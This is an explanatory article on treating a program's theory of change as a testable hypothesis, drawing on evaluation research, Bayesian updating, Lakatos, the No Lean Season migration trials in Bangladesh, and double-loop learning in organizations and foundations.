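# Theory of Change as a Revisable Hypothesis: Adaptive Programs, Learning-Oriented Grantmaking and Alignment Research

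## What a theory of change is and why it can be treated as a hypothesis

A theory of change explains how and why a set of activities should lead to a wanted result, and states the assumptions each step depends on. Aid agencies, charities and foundations write them for their programs, as do some AI safety research groups. A theory of change may be a page of prose, a diagram of boxes and arrows, or both. Many organizations write one at the start of a program and then don't revise it, but others treat it as a hypothesis, a set of guesses that the team should test and correct while the program is still running.

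An invented program shows the parts. Suppose a charity wants to help twelve-year-olds who have fallen behind in reading. It recruits university students, trains them for a weekend and sends them into schools to tutor pupils twice a week. Recruiting, training and tutoring are the activities. The outputs are what the program delivers, say 4,000 hours of tutoring a year. The outcomes are the changes in the world that follow: pupils read better, and at sixteen more of them pass their exams. The charity has a good deal of control over its outputs and much less over its outcomes, because between the two lie assumptions:

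1. Pupils turn up to most of the sessions.
2. A student with a weekend's training can teach reading competently.
3. Two sessions a week are enough to improve a pupil's reading.
4. Better reading lifts the pupil's work in other subjects.
5. The gain lasts until the exams, four years later.

The charity's staff may have argued for weeks about the second assumption without ever thinking about the fifth, and writing out the chain makes that omission hard to miss.

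### Where the idea came from

The idea developed among evaluators, who study whether social programs work. In 1972 the American sociologist Carol Weiss published an early version, a diagram of several ways teachers' visits to pupils' homes might raise reading scores. A teacher might understand the home culture better and teach in terms familiar to the child, parents might start encouraging homework, or someone might notice a health problem. Weiss urged evaluators to collect data on each link, as she recalled in a 1997 history of the idea, reprinted alongside Rogers's *Theory-Based Evaluation* (2007).

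*Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, a 1995 paper by Weiss, made the phrase "theory of change" popular. American foundations, including Ford and Annie E. Casey, were then funding "comprehensive community initiatives", programs that worked on schools, health, housing and jobs in a poor neighborhood all at once. Evaluators could not assign neighborhoods to these programs at random, as a drug trial assigns patients to treatments, and a change in the local unemployment rate could have many causes. The paper appeared in a volume on how to evaluate the initiatives, produced by a Roundtable at the Aspen Institute, an American policy organization. It proposed laying out a program's assumptions in as much detail as possible, then gathering data to see which of them hold and where the chain of assumptions breaks. Weiss had expected the book to be obscure, but evaluators and funders of community programs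 took up the idea with enthusiasm.

Aid agencies already had the logframe, a planning table with a column for assumptions, and many treated the theory of change as an extension of that column. The British aid ministry, DFID, seems to have been the first to require one from the organizations it funded. By 2014, most donors did (Valters 2014, *Theories of Change in International Development*). A year later, Valters reported that asking "What is your theory of change for that?" had become standard etiquette in development meetings.

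### Planning, persuading and learning

Organizations use a theory of change mainly to plan, to communicate with donors and to learn. When planning, they use it to decide which activities are worth the money. Donors want to know why 4,000 hours of tutoring deserve a grant, and will later ask what came of it. Organizations learn by finding out which of the theory's assumptions were wrong. These uses favor different kinds of document. A budget is easier to draw up when the theory doesn't change, and a confident theory helps a grant application. To learn, an organization needs to write down its doubts about the theory, and its staff need to feel free to change it.

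Valters studied this conflict at The Asia Foundation, a non-profit with offices in 18 Asian countries, through interviews and field research on its programs in Nepal, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Timor-Leste. In Sri Lanka, the foundation's theory held that supporting community mediation would improve access to justice, social harmony and relations between state and society. It had little evidence for the last two, but "state-society relations" was a strategic priority of DFID, the funder. In Nepal, local mediators themselves came to repeat similar claims that had little support. In Timor-Leste, an academic adviser deliberately wrote the theory in abstract terms. Some offices revisited their theories mainly because DFID required a new submission, and staff hesitated to change them partly because changes could cause trouble with the donor. Valters summarizes the pattern with a borrowed phrase,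 "accountability trumps learning".

The Philippines office was the exception. A program director there said he might go through three versions of a theory in one day, and that the exercise worked "because we never have to publish it". This is one person's explanation, and the study covers a single organization that was also a partner in the research. Donor pressure was also not the only cause, since the claims in Nepal had grown partly because project sites reported benefits that nobody had foreseen. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a team that has sold a theory to its funder has to tell that same funder if the theory turns out to be wrong.

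In a second paper, *Theories of Change*, Valters (2015) proposed four principles as a remedy. "Focus on process" means returning to the theory throughout the program and keeping the old versions as a record of what the team learned. "Prioritise learning" means, in part, that donors could hold a program accountable for how much it has learned and how it has adapted, as well as for its targets. "Be locally led" means involving the people the program is for, and the local staff who deal with them, from the start. "Think compass, not map" means not planning a whole route in advance when only parts of it are known. For instance, health workers know that fewer mothers die when women give birth in health centers, but they know much less about what brings women to a health center in a given district, so that is the part to experiment with.

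These principles rest on case studies and a workshop. Nobody had compared programs that followed them with programs that did not, and Valters concedes that the belief that more information leads to better decisions often lacks evidence. His observations better support his warning that a theory of change built on weak or selective evidence can create "a misleading sense of security". Everyone involved can point to a diagram and assume that someone has tested the causal links it shows.

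### What the word "hypothesis" adds

Valters insists in both papers that theories of change are hypotheses. A team that takes this seriously, rather than treating its theory as a plan or vision, accepts that any link in the chain may be false. It should be able to say how confident it is in each link, and each link should predict something that someone could observe.

The first commitment has some empirical support. *Theory based evaluation in practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) reviewed six published evaluations that had followed a program's theory, and found that none of the original theories was completely right. The sample is small, but the result is to be expected, because a theory with several uncertain steps is less likely to be right about all of them than about any one.

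Say the tutoring charity is 80% confident in each of its five assumptions, which would be generous for some of them. If the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is the product:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So a chain of five fairly safe links is about twice as likely to fail somewhere as to hold. To be 80% sure of the whole chain, the charity would need to be nearly 96% sure of every link. Longer chains are less likely to hold. Weiss listed 15 steps between offering job training to disadvantaged young people and seeing them settled in regular work, including hearing of the training, signing up, attending, learning, looking for jobs and finding employers who will hire them. If each of 15 independent links is 80% likely to hold, the whole chain has less than a 4% chance. Weiss did not do this calculation, but she cited the weakness of the links to explain why even the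 best such programs raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent.

Real links are seldom independent. A good head teacher might get pupils to attend, support the tutors and help the gains last, so these links would tend to hold or fail together. The chance that the whole chain holds would then be higher, though at most 80%. A team can account for this by estimating how likely each link is to hold if the earlier ones did, and multiplying those probabilities instead. A program may also have more than one route to its goal. If tutoring could raise exam results either through reading or through having an older student to look up to, and each route independently had a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 55%. Weiss therefore advised evaluators to follow several theories at once and to drop a route only when the evidence shows its effects have faded away.

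Degrees of confidence are also useful because there is a rule for changing them. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the link is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The third assumption is that two sessions a week are enough. Confidence of 80% in it means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the charity has checked that pupils attend and tutors teach well, and after a year the pupils read no better than similar pupils without tutors. The test was short and noisy, so the staff think there was a 20% chance of this result even if the assumption is true, against 80% if it is false. Multiplying the original odds by the ratio of these chances, 1/4, gives new odds of 1 to 1, so confidence drops from 80% to 50%. That drop is worrying but hardly justifies shutting the program.

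Now suppose the evidence had been a letter of praise from the head teacher, who would have written it with 90% probability whether or not the theory was true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. Much of the evidence programs collect is like this. Weiss foresaw a related problem, that people would state their theories too vaguely for any data to count against them, and suggested spelling out what a theory does *not* assume as well as what it does.

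### Theory failure and implementation failure

When the result is bad, the team has to work out which part of the hypothesis was wrong, or whether the program tested the hypothesis at all. In 1967 Edward Suchman, another American evaluator, distinguished theory failure from implementation failure. In a theory failure, people carry out the program as planned, but the causal idea behind it is wrong. In an implementation failure, they do not carry it out as planned, so they do not properly test the idea. If the charity finds only half its tutors and exam results stay flat, it has learned very little about whether tutoring works.

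*The Essence of Program Theory*, a textbook chapter, uses an imaginary program to show how data on the middle of the chain can distinguish the two. The program hands out an apple a day, on the theory that the vitamin C in apples improves health.

| Apples delivered | Apples eaten | Vitamin C up | Health better | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | Implementation failure |
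| yes | no | no | no | Engagement failure (first causal link) |
| yes | yes | no | no | Theory failure, early link |
| yes | yes | yes | no | Theory failure, later link |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | Consistent with the theory |
| yes | yes | no | yes | Theory failure: apples work by another path |

An evaluator who measured only health could not tell the first four rows apart, or the last two. A team pleased with its results is most likely to overlook the bottom row, where health improved, but perhaps because people ate apples in place of potato chips. If the team still believed in vitamin C, it might switch to vitamin pills and lose the whole benefit. Measuring every column still leaves some doubt because, as Chen points out, the treatment may have been too weak or the measurement too crude to show an effect.

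In practice, the line can be hard to draw. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, discuss a Florida county where members of 33 organizations helped set up a program to coordinate services for patients leaving state mental hospitals. After two years, an evaluator compared the county with a similar one that had no coordinator. In the coordinated county, 46.9% of patients went back to hospital, compared with 38.5% in the other. But the coordinated patients had also received less help. Only 71.9% got any service from a community agency, compared with 91.7% in the other county, and only 36.3% had their first contact within a month, compared with 81.3%.

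This could be read as an implementation failure, since the patients never got the coordinated care that was supposed to help them. It could equally be read as a failure of one step in the theory, that a coordinating program will get services to patients. Chatterjee and colleagues lean towards the second reading, at least in that they refuse to write such results off as bad delivery. The two counties were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have mattered. A team should decide beforehand which steps count as delivery and which as theory, because afterwards it will be tempted to blame delivery for everything.

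### Does a hunch deserve the name?

Some critics think "theory" is too generous a word for most theories of change. Cieslik and Leeuwis write in *Theorising Theories of Change in International Development* that a scientific theory of social change should follow a scientific method and generalize to some degree beyond the case at hand. Most theories of change do neither. They rely on the common sense of the people running the program and on evaluations of similar programs, preferably randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which assign a program by chance so that the groups with and without it can be compared. Even a successful trial does not show that the theory was right. Village meetings meant to teach farmers about a new technology may succeed because they settled a local quarrel, a case that belongs in the bottom row of the apple table.

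The evaluator Daniel Stufflebeam was harsher, writing in 2001 that there was little to recommend theory-based evaluation because doing it properly was usually not feasible and botched attempts could do harm. Rogers grants that many program theories are poor, such as those of health campaigns that still assume better knowledge will change attitudes and then behavior, an idea long discredited. She replies that people can improve a bad theory, and cites a Johns Hopkins University center that replaced a model of this kind with better ones.

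Cieslik and Leeuwis would also keep hunches. They defend common sense and want more of it from frontline staff and local people, who can see where a theory fits badly, though they caution against romanticizing local voices. They also want to draw on ideas from history and sociology about how change has happened before. They overreach in claiming that trial results can never be generalized. A good trial elsewhere is weak evidence about a program here, but it can still change our estimate of how likely the program is to work.

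Weiss suggested more modestly in her 1997 history that much of the quarrel goes away if "theory" means the professional logic behind a program. That definition is enough for treating a theory of change as a hypothesis. Even a hunch can serve if it is definite enough to turn out wrong, though it should start with less confidence than a link supported by decades of research. But hunches are easy to reinterpret after the results come in. If a year of tutoring leaves reading scores flat, the charity can claim that its real aim was self-esteem all along. Calling the theory a hypothesis does not prevent this, so the six tests of a disciplined revision are meant to catch it.

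## How to tell a disciplined revision from an excuse

Suppose the tutoring charity's pupils read no better after a year. The charity might blame poor training and try again with better-trained tutors. If the second year goes no better, it could blame the school timetable, then a flu outbreak, then a head teacher who lost interest. Any of these explanations may be true, but if the charity can always find another, it will never conclude that tutoring doesn't work.

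### A failed prediction does not name the culprit

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it from physics to all knowledge. A theory predicts very little by itself. To work out where a planet will be, an astronomer needs Newton's law of gravity, but also has to assume how many other bodies are pulling on the planet and that the telescope is accurate. If T is the theory, A₁ to Aₙ are these extra assumptions and O is the predicted observation, a failed prediction looks like this:

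If a theory of change and its assumptions together predict an outcome, and that outcome does not happen, then the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false.

When a prediction fails, the evidence doesn't settle how we should respond, because we can't test a hypothesis in isolation from other assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this "holist underdetermination." In a social program, the hypothesis is the causal idea, and the other assumptions are that staff did their jobs, the year was normal and the survey measured the right thing. Suchman's distinction between theory failure and implementation failure sorts the possible explanations into two groups, but a team can't tell from a bad result alone which group is to blame.

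When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to keep the theory and change one of the assumptions used with it. In the 1840s, Uranus was departing from the path that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin looked near the place Le Verrier gave them and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed from the theory's predictions, and Le Verrier later proposed that a planet even closer to the sun, called Vulcan, was the cause. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades and never found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

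### Lakatos's answer

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a way to judge such rescues in 1970. He thought scientists were entitled to protect a central idea and adjust the assumptions around it, even after a failed prediction. He called a revision progressive if it makes new, checkable predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only explains the failure away.

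The proposal that Neptune existed is the classic example of a progressive revision. The proposal of Vulcan was also fair, because astronomers could use it to work out where to look. Its supporters would have been making excuses if they had responded to every failed search by claiming that the planet was smaller and dimmer.

The new prediction can be modest. If poor training explains the tutoring charity's result, then pupils whose tutors were experienced teachers should have improved even in the first year. The charity can check this with data it already has. If those pupils did no better than the rest, the charity has reason to doubt the training explanation before anyone pays for a second year.

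Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating line of research could recover, so his rule can't be used to decide when to give up. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit the rule forbids nothing. This matters more for a charity than for a physicist, because each extra year of waiting uses money that could have helped someone else. A charity therefore also needs some commitments about dates and evidence.

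### Six tests

The following tests are this reference's own synthesis of Lakatos and the evaluation literature. A revision is disciplined if:

1. The team wrote down and dated the theory before the evidence came in.
2. The team said in advance what evidence would count against the theory.
3. The people reviewing the evidence had the power to change the plan.
4. The evidence could have come out otherwise.
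5. The team recorded the change and the reason for it, and kept the old version.
6. The new version makes a prediction that someone can check.

The first two tests protect against hindsight and build on Weiss's advice to spell out what a theory does not assume. An office that updates its theory of change only because a donor wants a new document will usually fail the third test. The head teacher's letter of praise fails the fourth, because it would have arrived whether or not tutoring worked. The fifth follows Valters's advice to keep old versions. If the tutoring charity replaces "exam results" with "self-esteem", only the old version will show that it changed its goal. The sixth test comes from Lakatos.

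A revision can pass all six tests and still be wrong, as the Vulcan hypothesis was. The tests are about how a team changes its mind, and they make someone more likely to notice the mistake.

### No Lean Season: the promising trials

No Lean Season, a program in Bangladesh, is a hard case because people can reasonably disagree about which part of it failed. In the northern region of Rangpur, farm work is scarce between planting and the main rice harvest, when food prices also rise. Many landless families skip meals from September to early November. A third to a half of them send someone, almost always a man, to work elsewhere in the country. Others can't raise the bus fare, or can't risk losing it if the migrant finds no work. The theory of change was that a small loan or grant would lead some of these families to send someone who would otherwise have stayed home, and that the migrant's earnings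 would buy food.

Economists tested this in 2008 with 1,900 households in 100 villages. *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* (2017), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that 58% of households offered money sent a migrant, compared with 36% of the rest, and that loans worked about as well as grants. One and three years later, the migration rate among families offered money was still 8 to 10 percentage points above the control group's, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale*.

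A 2014 trial with 5,792 households had even better results. In the control villages, 34% of households sent a migrant. Where researchers offered grants to about 14% of eligible households, 59% of those offered one sent a migrant. Where they offered grants to about 70%, the share rose to 74%. People in Rangpur often travel in groups, so a neighbor's departure may make it easier to go.

There was also a trial in 2013, with 7,638 households, which the researchers considered a failure. They thought strikes and political violence had kept people from traveling that year. GiveWell found this plausible but had not investigated it thoroughly. The explanation may well be right, but the results were still unpublished in late 2018, so outsiders could not check it.

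### The null result of 2017

Evidence Action, an American non-profit that expands programs with good trial results, ran No Lean Season with a local partner, a Bangladeshi microfinance organization. In 2017 it expanded the program and tested it again. Researchers randomly chose 40 of the partner's roughly 110 branches to offer loans in selected villages. About 158,000 households were eligible, and 40,557 received loans. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that migration rose by 4 percentage points in the districts where the pilots had taken place, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and that there was no clear gain in earnings or food.

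GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*, published in late 2018, gives three possible explanations. The program's field staff might have lent to people who would have migrated anyway, which Evidence Action could perhaps fix. Severe floods might have made 2017 a bad year, in which case the program would work in some years but not others. Or the program might not work at scale for some unknown reason, in which case it had little future. GiveWell did not know how much weight to give each explanation. It had expected the program to achieve 80% of the extra migration seen in the best arm of the 2014 trial. It cut that figure to 40%, which halved its estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness. GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed to remove the program from the list of top charities.

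Evidence Action itself hypothesized that implementation had gone wrong. Its chief executive, Kanika Bahl, told Apolitical, a website for public servants, that the partner had planned to survey 100,000 households but surveyed 160,000, with no increase in the number of loans. She stressed that this was only a hypothesis. There is good evidence at least for the loan shortage. The partner had registered a plan for 40,000 loans with the government and could not raise the number. Only 62% of the households that accepted an offer received the money.

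The 2017 trial could not rule out that the loans worked as well as before and the only problem was that there were too few of them. In 2008, 42% of the households offered money took it and migrated, and migration rose by 22 points, so about half of those households would not have migrated without the offer. In 2017, only 23% of eligible households took a loan and migrated. If half of these would also have stayed home without a loan, migration should have risen by very roughly 12 points. The measured rise was 4 points, but the margin of error was about 10 points either way, so a true rise of 12 was still possible.

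The researchers thought it more likely that the loans had gone to the wrong people. Of the loan officers they surveyed, 85% had started the job with a target number of loans, and most hit it almost exactly. Officers can meet a target more easily by lending to people who already plan to leave, because persuading a hesitant family takes several visits and may fail. GiveWell reports that officers revisited only 20% of the households that had first said they weren't interested, even though 60% of those they revisited then accepted. Most second visits also took place in November and December, when much of the lean season was over.

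### The second trial and the closure

For the 2018 season, Evidence Action changed the program and arranged another large trial. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action's No Lean Season* (2018), it dropped the loan targets and went back to the stricter eligibility rules of the pilots. Households now had to own little land and have missed meals in the last lean season, whereas in 2017 either one had been enough. Officers' instructions now included reaching people who would not otherwise migrate. The number of loans rose to nearly 90,000. Evidence Action paused fundraising for the program until the results came in.

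The researchers also prepared for another disappointment. In February 2019, while data collection was still under way, *No Lean Season 2017-2019 Pre-Analysis Plan* (Bryan, Mobarak, Naguib and colleagues, 2019) listed five explanations to consider if the trials' results differed: lending to the wrong households, problems in how officers enforced the condition that borrowers migrate, an abnormal year in 2017, side effects of the program's size, and economic growth that had made migration less necessary. For each one, the plan named the data the researchers would use, such as officers' reports of quotas for the first and wages in control villages for the last.

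That same month, the partnership broke down. Evidence Action's staff reported that the partner had told them the program's government approval was forged and that an official might have asked for a bribe. Evidence Action ended the contract and hired outside investigators, who could not confirm that anyone had paid a bribe. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* attributes the gaps in the investigation largely to the partner's refusal to cooperate. Anonymous commenters below that post dispute this and say the partner wanted to fight the demand in court.

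Evidence Action closed the program in June 2019, before the second trial had reported. *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* explains that finding a new partner and rebuilding could take one or two years, and that after the 2017 result, the organization thought it could do more good elsewhere. It said explicitly that it had not concluded that migration subsidies fail. Its later summary calls it "unclear" whether they are a cost-effective answer to seasonal poverty.

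The results of the second trial were mixed. Mitchell and colleagues found that offering a loan raised migration by 12 percentage points in the two pilot districts. They had expected about 40, based on the 2014 trial, although 12 was not statistically distinguishable from the smaller effect found in 2008. The offer had no effect in the six new districts, even though the people there looked similar in the data.

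Their main explanation, which they call "delegation risk", is a version of the lending-to-the-wrong-people hypothesis. Managers can't tell whether a migrant with a loan would have gone without it, so they can't reward officers for finding the people the program is meant for. They reward the number of loans instead, and officers turn to regular migrants. Dropping the official targets removed only part of this pressure, because officers who made few loans were still unlikely to keep their jobs. Only about half the eligible households remembered being offered a loan, and those who did tended to have a history of migrating. From these figures, the researchers estimate that among households willing to take a loan, regular migrants received nearly twice as much of the officers' effort as people who needed the loan to go.

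This evidence is suggestive, and the paper is a draft marked as preliminary. A man who was leaving anyway may just be more likely to remember an offer of bus fare. The estimate of effort also assumes that the mix of households had not changed since 2008. The explanation doesn't account for the new districts. Mobarak had also worked on the pilots, so he had some stake in the original idea. But the data could have contradicted the hypothesis. If officers had spread their effort evenly, past migration should not have predicted so strongly who remembered an offer. The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that mass migration had used up the available jobs, and found no sign of it in untreated villages surrounded by treated ones.

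Whether this counts as theory failure or implementation failure depends on how much the theory claimed. The evidence supports fairly well the claim that bus fare lets some poor families migrate, but not the claim that a large lender's staff will find those families. Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2019) argue more generally in *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* that the management a large program needs can weaken the program even if the service hardly changes. If a program can only run at scale with that kind of management, then the management belongs in its theory of change, just as getting services to patients belonged in the theory in the Florida case.

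### Scoring the revision

Evidence Action made the revision scored here in 2018. It kept the idea that loans increase migration, blamed how the program had delivered them, and changed the delivery.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dated theory | Pass | The researchers registered the study, and the dated history of their plan begins in January 2018, months before they had results to share. |
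| 2. Contrary evidence named | Partly | They specified the outcomes and a test for zero effect, but Evidence Action's statement on the closure gives no result that would have made it stop. |
| 3. Power to change the plan | Pass | After the 2017 result, Evidence Action redesigned the program and stopped fundraising. |
| 4. Could have come out otherwise | Pass | A randomized control group could show that the program had no effect, and in 2017 it did. |
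| 5. Change recorded | Mostly | The plan gives dated changes and a reason for the new eligibility rules, but the 2013 trial was still unpublished. |
| 6. Checkable prediction | Pass | If delivery was the problem, migration should rise once the program fixed it, and the second trial could check this. |

This is a good score. GiveWell, which had dealt with hundreds of organizations by then, wrote that very few had tested their own programs as rigorously. The fourth test mattered most, because anyone relying on the partner's own records would have concluded that the program was working as well as ever. In those records, 41% of eligible households took a loan and migrated in 2018, almost the same as the 42% in 2008.

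The case is weakest on the second test. Evidence Action had said that the 2018 trial would determine the program's future, but it hadn't specified what figure would justify continuing, so a 12-point rise in two districts and none in six others could have supported either continuing or stopping. The break with the partner meant it never had to choose. Closing was still sensible, because only a very good result would have justified a year or two of rebuilding, and the trial didn't produce one. But Evidence Action closed the program because its time was better used elsewhere, which left the theory unsettled.

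### Dividing the blame with numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a bad result should lower a team's confidence in its theory when poor implementation could also explain the result. Suppose a program gets a null result. Before seeing it, the team was 70% confident in its theory and 60% confident that implementation was sound, and the two are independent. The probability of a null result was 10% if the theory was right and implementation was sound, and 95% otherwise.

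| Theory | Implementation | Before | Chance of a null | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 42% | 10% | 7% |
| Right | Poor | 28% | 95% | 45% |
| Wrong | Sound | 18% | 95% | 29% |
| Wrong | Poor | 12% | 95% | 19% |

Each figure in the last column is the "before" figure multiplied by the chance of a null, then divided by the sum of those products across all four rows, which is about 59%. Adding the first two rows of that column gives the new confidence in the theory, about 52%. Adding the first and third gives the new confidence in the implementation, about 36%. Confidence in the implementation falls more because the team trusted it less to begin with, but confidence in the theory falls too.

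At 52%, a second test makes sense. Naguib, one of the No Lean Season investigators, has since modeled this kind of choice and found that funders who rely on a single study do markedly worse than those who plan when to evaluate again. Suppose the second test also gives a null, and this time the team has verified that implementation was sound. Now the null has a probability of 10% if the theory is right and 95% if it is wrong:

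(0.52 × 0.10) ÷ (0.52 × 0.10 + 0.48 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

Confidence in the theory falls to about 10%. If the team had not checked, and had gone into the second round again 60% sure of its implementation, confidence would have fallen only to about 33%. It would have taken four unchecked null results in total to lower it to 10%.

In the same calculation, suppose the team makes an excuse after each null result by declaring, without checking, that implementation was certainly poor. On that assumption, a null result is 95% likely whether the theory is right or wrong, so confidence in the theory stays at 70% however many times the program fails.

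No Lean Season's second trial doesn't fit the simple account, because its result was mixed and nobody could verify the implementation. The partner's records looked fine, but half the households didn't remember receiving a loan offer. The researchers couldn't compare the records with the responses household by household, because they had kept the evaluation strictly separate from the lending to see how the program would run without researchers monitoring it.

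## Double-loop learning in organizations and foundations

In 2018 Evidence Action changed how it delivered its loans in Bangladesh but kept its assumption that loans increase migration. Chris Argyris of Harvard and Donald Schön of MIT would have called this single-loop learning. In *Theory in Practice* (1974) and *Organizational Learning* (1978), they contrasted it with double-loop learning, in which people also question the goals and assumptions behind their actions.

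The usual illustration of single-loop and double-loop learning is a thermostat. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, a reprint of a 1977 paper, describes one set to 68 degrees. Turning the heat on or off to keep the room at that temperature is single-loop learning because the thermostat doesn't question the setting. A thermostat that could ask whether 68 degrees was the right setting would be capable of double-loop learning.

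Argyris and Schön used the term "governing variables" for what single-loop learning leaves unchanged. *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts* (Caceres Auqui and Furlan, 2023) defines these as the values, beliefs or assumptions that people act on, which may differ from the ones they profess.

Whether a change counts as single-loop or double-loop learning depends on which assumption we treat as governing. If the tutoring charity responds to flat reading scores by adding a third weekly session, it gives up the assumption that two sessions are enough but still assumes that tutoring is what these pupils need. Most people would call that single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether the pupils' real trouble is poor eyesight, or bad teaching in their ordinary lessons.

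Double-loop learning isn't always better. A thermostat that changed its target temperature every minute would be useless. Changing a goal can also be an excuse, as it was when the tutoring charity switched its goal to self-esteem, so a double-loop revision has to pass the same six tests as any other revision.

### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

Argyris and Schön thought double-loop learning was rare because people don't know which assumptions they are acting on. They distinguished a person's espoused theory, which the person gives when asked to explain their behavior, from their theory-in-use, which guides the behavior and which an observer has to infer from it. For example, a director may sincerely believe that she welcomes bad news, yet move everyone who brings it to a worse project.

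Nearly everyone Argyris and Schön studied had much the same theory-in-use, which they named Model I. People following it try to stay in control, win, avoid expressing negative feelings and be as rational as possible. Most of the people studied espoused something closer to Model II, which means seeking valid information, letting others make free and informed choices, and monitoring the results.

When many people in an organization follow Model I, they develop defensive routines, which are habits and policies that protect people from embarrassment or threat and so prevent them from learning. Suppose a manager makes a mistake and her colleagues tactfully hide its effects from her. She can't correct it, and her colleagues can't easily discuss it later without admitting they hid it. Argyris describes staff keeping "j.i.c." (just in case) files so they are ready if their superiors ask questions.

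An organization can still correct many errors under these conditions. It will usually fix errors that everyone can see and that don't seriously threaten anyone, or errors that would be more dangerous to hide than to admit. A mistaken objective rarely fits either description, because someone senior chose it.

Collecting more data may not help. The top managers of a large newspaper, who treated one another as rivals, told Argyris that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the rivalry. He doubted it but helped them get technical advice. A year later some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were now hidden inside the new system. The managers who had most opposed working on the rivalry itself admitted that the system had reduced their chances of dealing with it.

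### How good the evidence is

Argyris and Schön gathered their evidence through what they called action research. They watched people at work to infer their theories-in-use, interviewed them about their espoused theories, and showed them the results. They also had participants write up cases in two columns, usually with what people said in one and the writer's unspoken thoughts in the other. Finally, they coached participants in new ways of acting.

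Observation suits this theory because interviews alone would capture only what people espouse. But the researchers who devised the theory also inferred the hidden assumptions and ran the coaching. Inferences about what someone assumes are hard to check, and if a manager denies being defensive, a believer in the theory can treat the denial as another defense. The newspaper case is more convincing because Argyris and the managers expected different things and the managers later conceded he was right, but it is a single case reported by Argyris himself.

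Argyris acknowledged that nobody had yet done the research needed to recommend workable remedies. He also cited findings that people could learn the new behaviors well and still be unable to use them in everyday life.

Later researchers have cited double-loop learning far more often than they have observed it. Caceres Auqui and Furlan reviewed 128 studies published between 1974 and 2021, of which 45 were mainly about detecting or measuring double-loop learning. Nineteen of those looked for changes in what people did, but only one used observation, as a supplement to other data. Another 13 looked for changes in beliefs, and only one of these relied mainly on observation. That study followed a company that had begun reporting on its social and environmental performance, and found little evidence of double-loop learning.

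The rest of these 32 studies relied mostly on questionnaires, interviews or documents, and the surveys typically asked for general impressions. This is a serious weakness if Argyris and Schön were right, because people who don't know their theory-in-use will report their espoused theory instead. The review excluded works by Argyris and Schön, so it understates how much observation there has been. Still, we can't judge from these studies how common double-loop learning is.

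Some practitioners also suspect that double-loop learning is rare. In an email discussion among aid workers started by Pellini (2020), *The difference between being flexible and adaptive*, Chris Roche, a professor of development practice, wrote that a number of programs had found ways to adjust their procedures, but fewer could question the mental models behind their work.

An outsider can at least compare records from different years. Argyris and Schön's later book, *Organizational learning II*, similarly notes that showing improved performance requires data from different points in time. For a funder, the useful records are its dated strategies and its budgets. The budgets are probably the better guide to its theory-in-use, since a foundation can announce a new way of thinking and keep funding the same things.

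### Why foundations can avoid the question

A foundation with an endowment can follow a bad theory for decades and still have money to give away, whereas a company with a bad theory loses customers and a politician with one may lose an election. The foundation's grantees are often the first to see that a strategy isn't working, but they may not say so because they want the next grant.

This independence makes it easier both to experiment and to avoid admitting error. A foundation could drop a failed theory without asking shareholders or voters. Christine Letts, commenting on a 2014 article about foundation strategy, found it confounding that foundations with so much freedom constrain themselves so heavily. Mark Speich, responding to the same article from Europe, described a tradition there that discouraged open discussion of failures.

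Cascadia Consulting Group's *Planning for Monitoring, Learning, and Evaluation at Small- to Medium-Sized Foundations* (2016), based on desk research and interviews for the Oak Foundation, found that foundations had fairly clear procedures for monitoring and evaluation but had paid less attention to learning. The foundations were more open about their goals and how they made grants than about how they judged their own performance or what they had learned. Some organizations do more; GiveWell conducts lookbacks, for example, and others keep public mistake logs.

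In a 2013 survey of 31 foundations, half said their spending on evaluation had increased relative to their grantmaking over the previous two years. The median foundation spent about 2% of its grantmaking budget on formal evaluation. These figures measure how much foundations spent on evaluation, not whether they changed their strategies because of what they found.

Patrizi, Heid Thompson and colleagues (2013) describe three traps that keep foundations from learning in *Eyes Wide Open*. They drew on their experience working with foundations, surveys of foundation practice, and research about systems and business strategy. Their list is best read as informed diagnosis, since these sources don't establish how often each trap changes a result.

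The first trap is "linearity and certainty bias", which means framing a strategy as a chain of certain causes and effects and ignoring the complexity around it. A foundation that funds the tutoring charity might write "4,000 hours of tutoring will raise exam results" in its strategy and leave out the five assumptions in between.

The "autopilot effect" begins once the grants are made. Foundation staff distance themselves from the strategy and so learn nothing from how it is carried out. The tutors may know by November that pupils are skipping sessions, but the program officer is already busy with another strategy.

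"Indicator blindness" comes from tracking progress with measures based on the strategy's own assumptions. If a foundation that funds reading tutoring counts only tutoring hours and reading scores, it won't notice that pupils are missing math lessons to attend.

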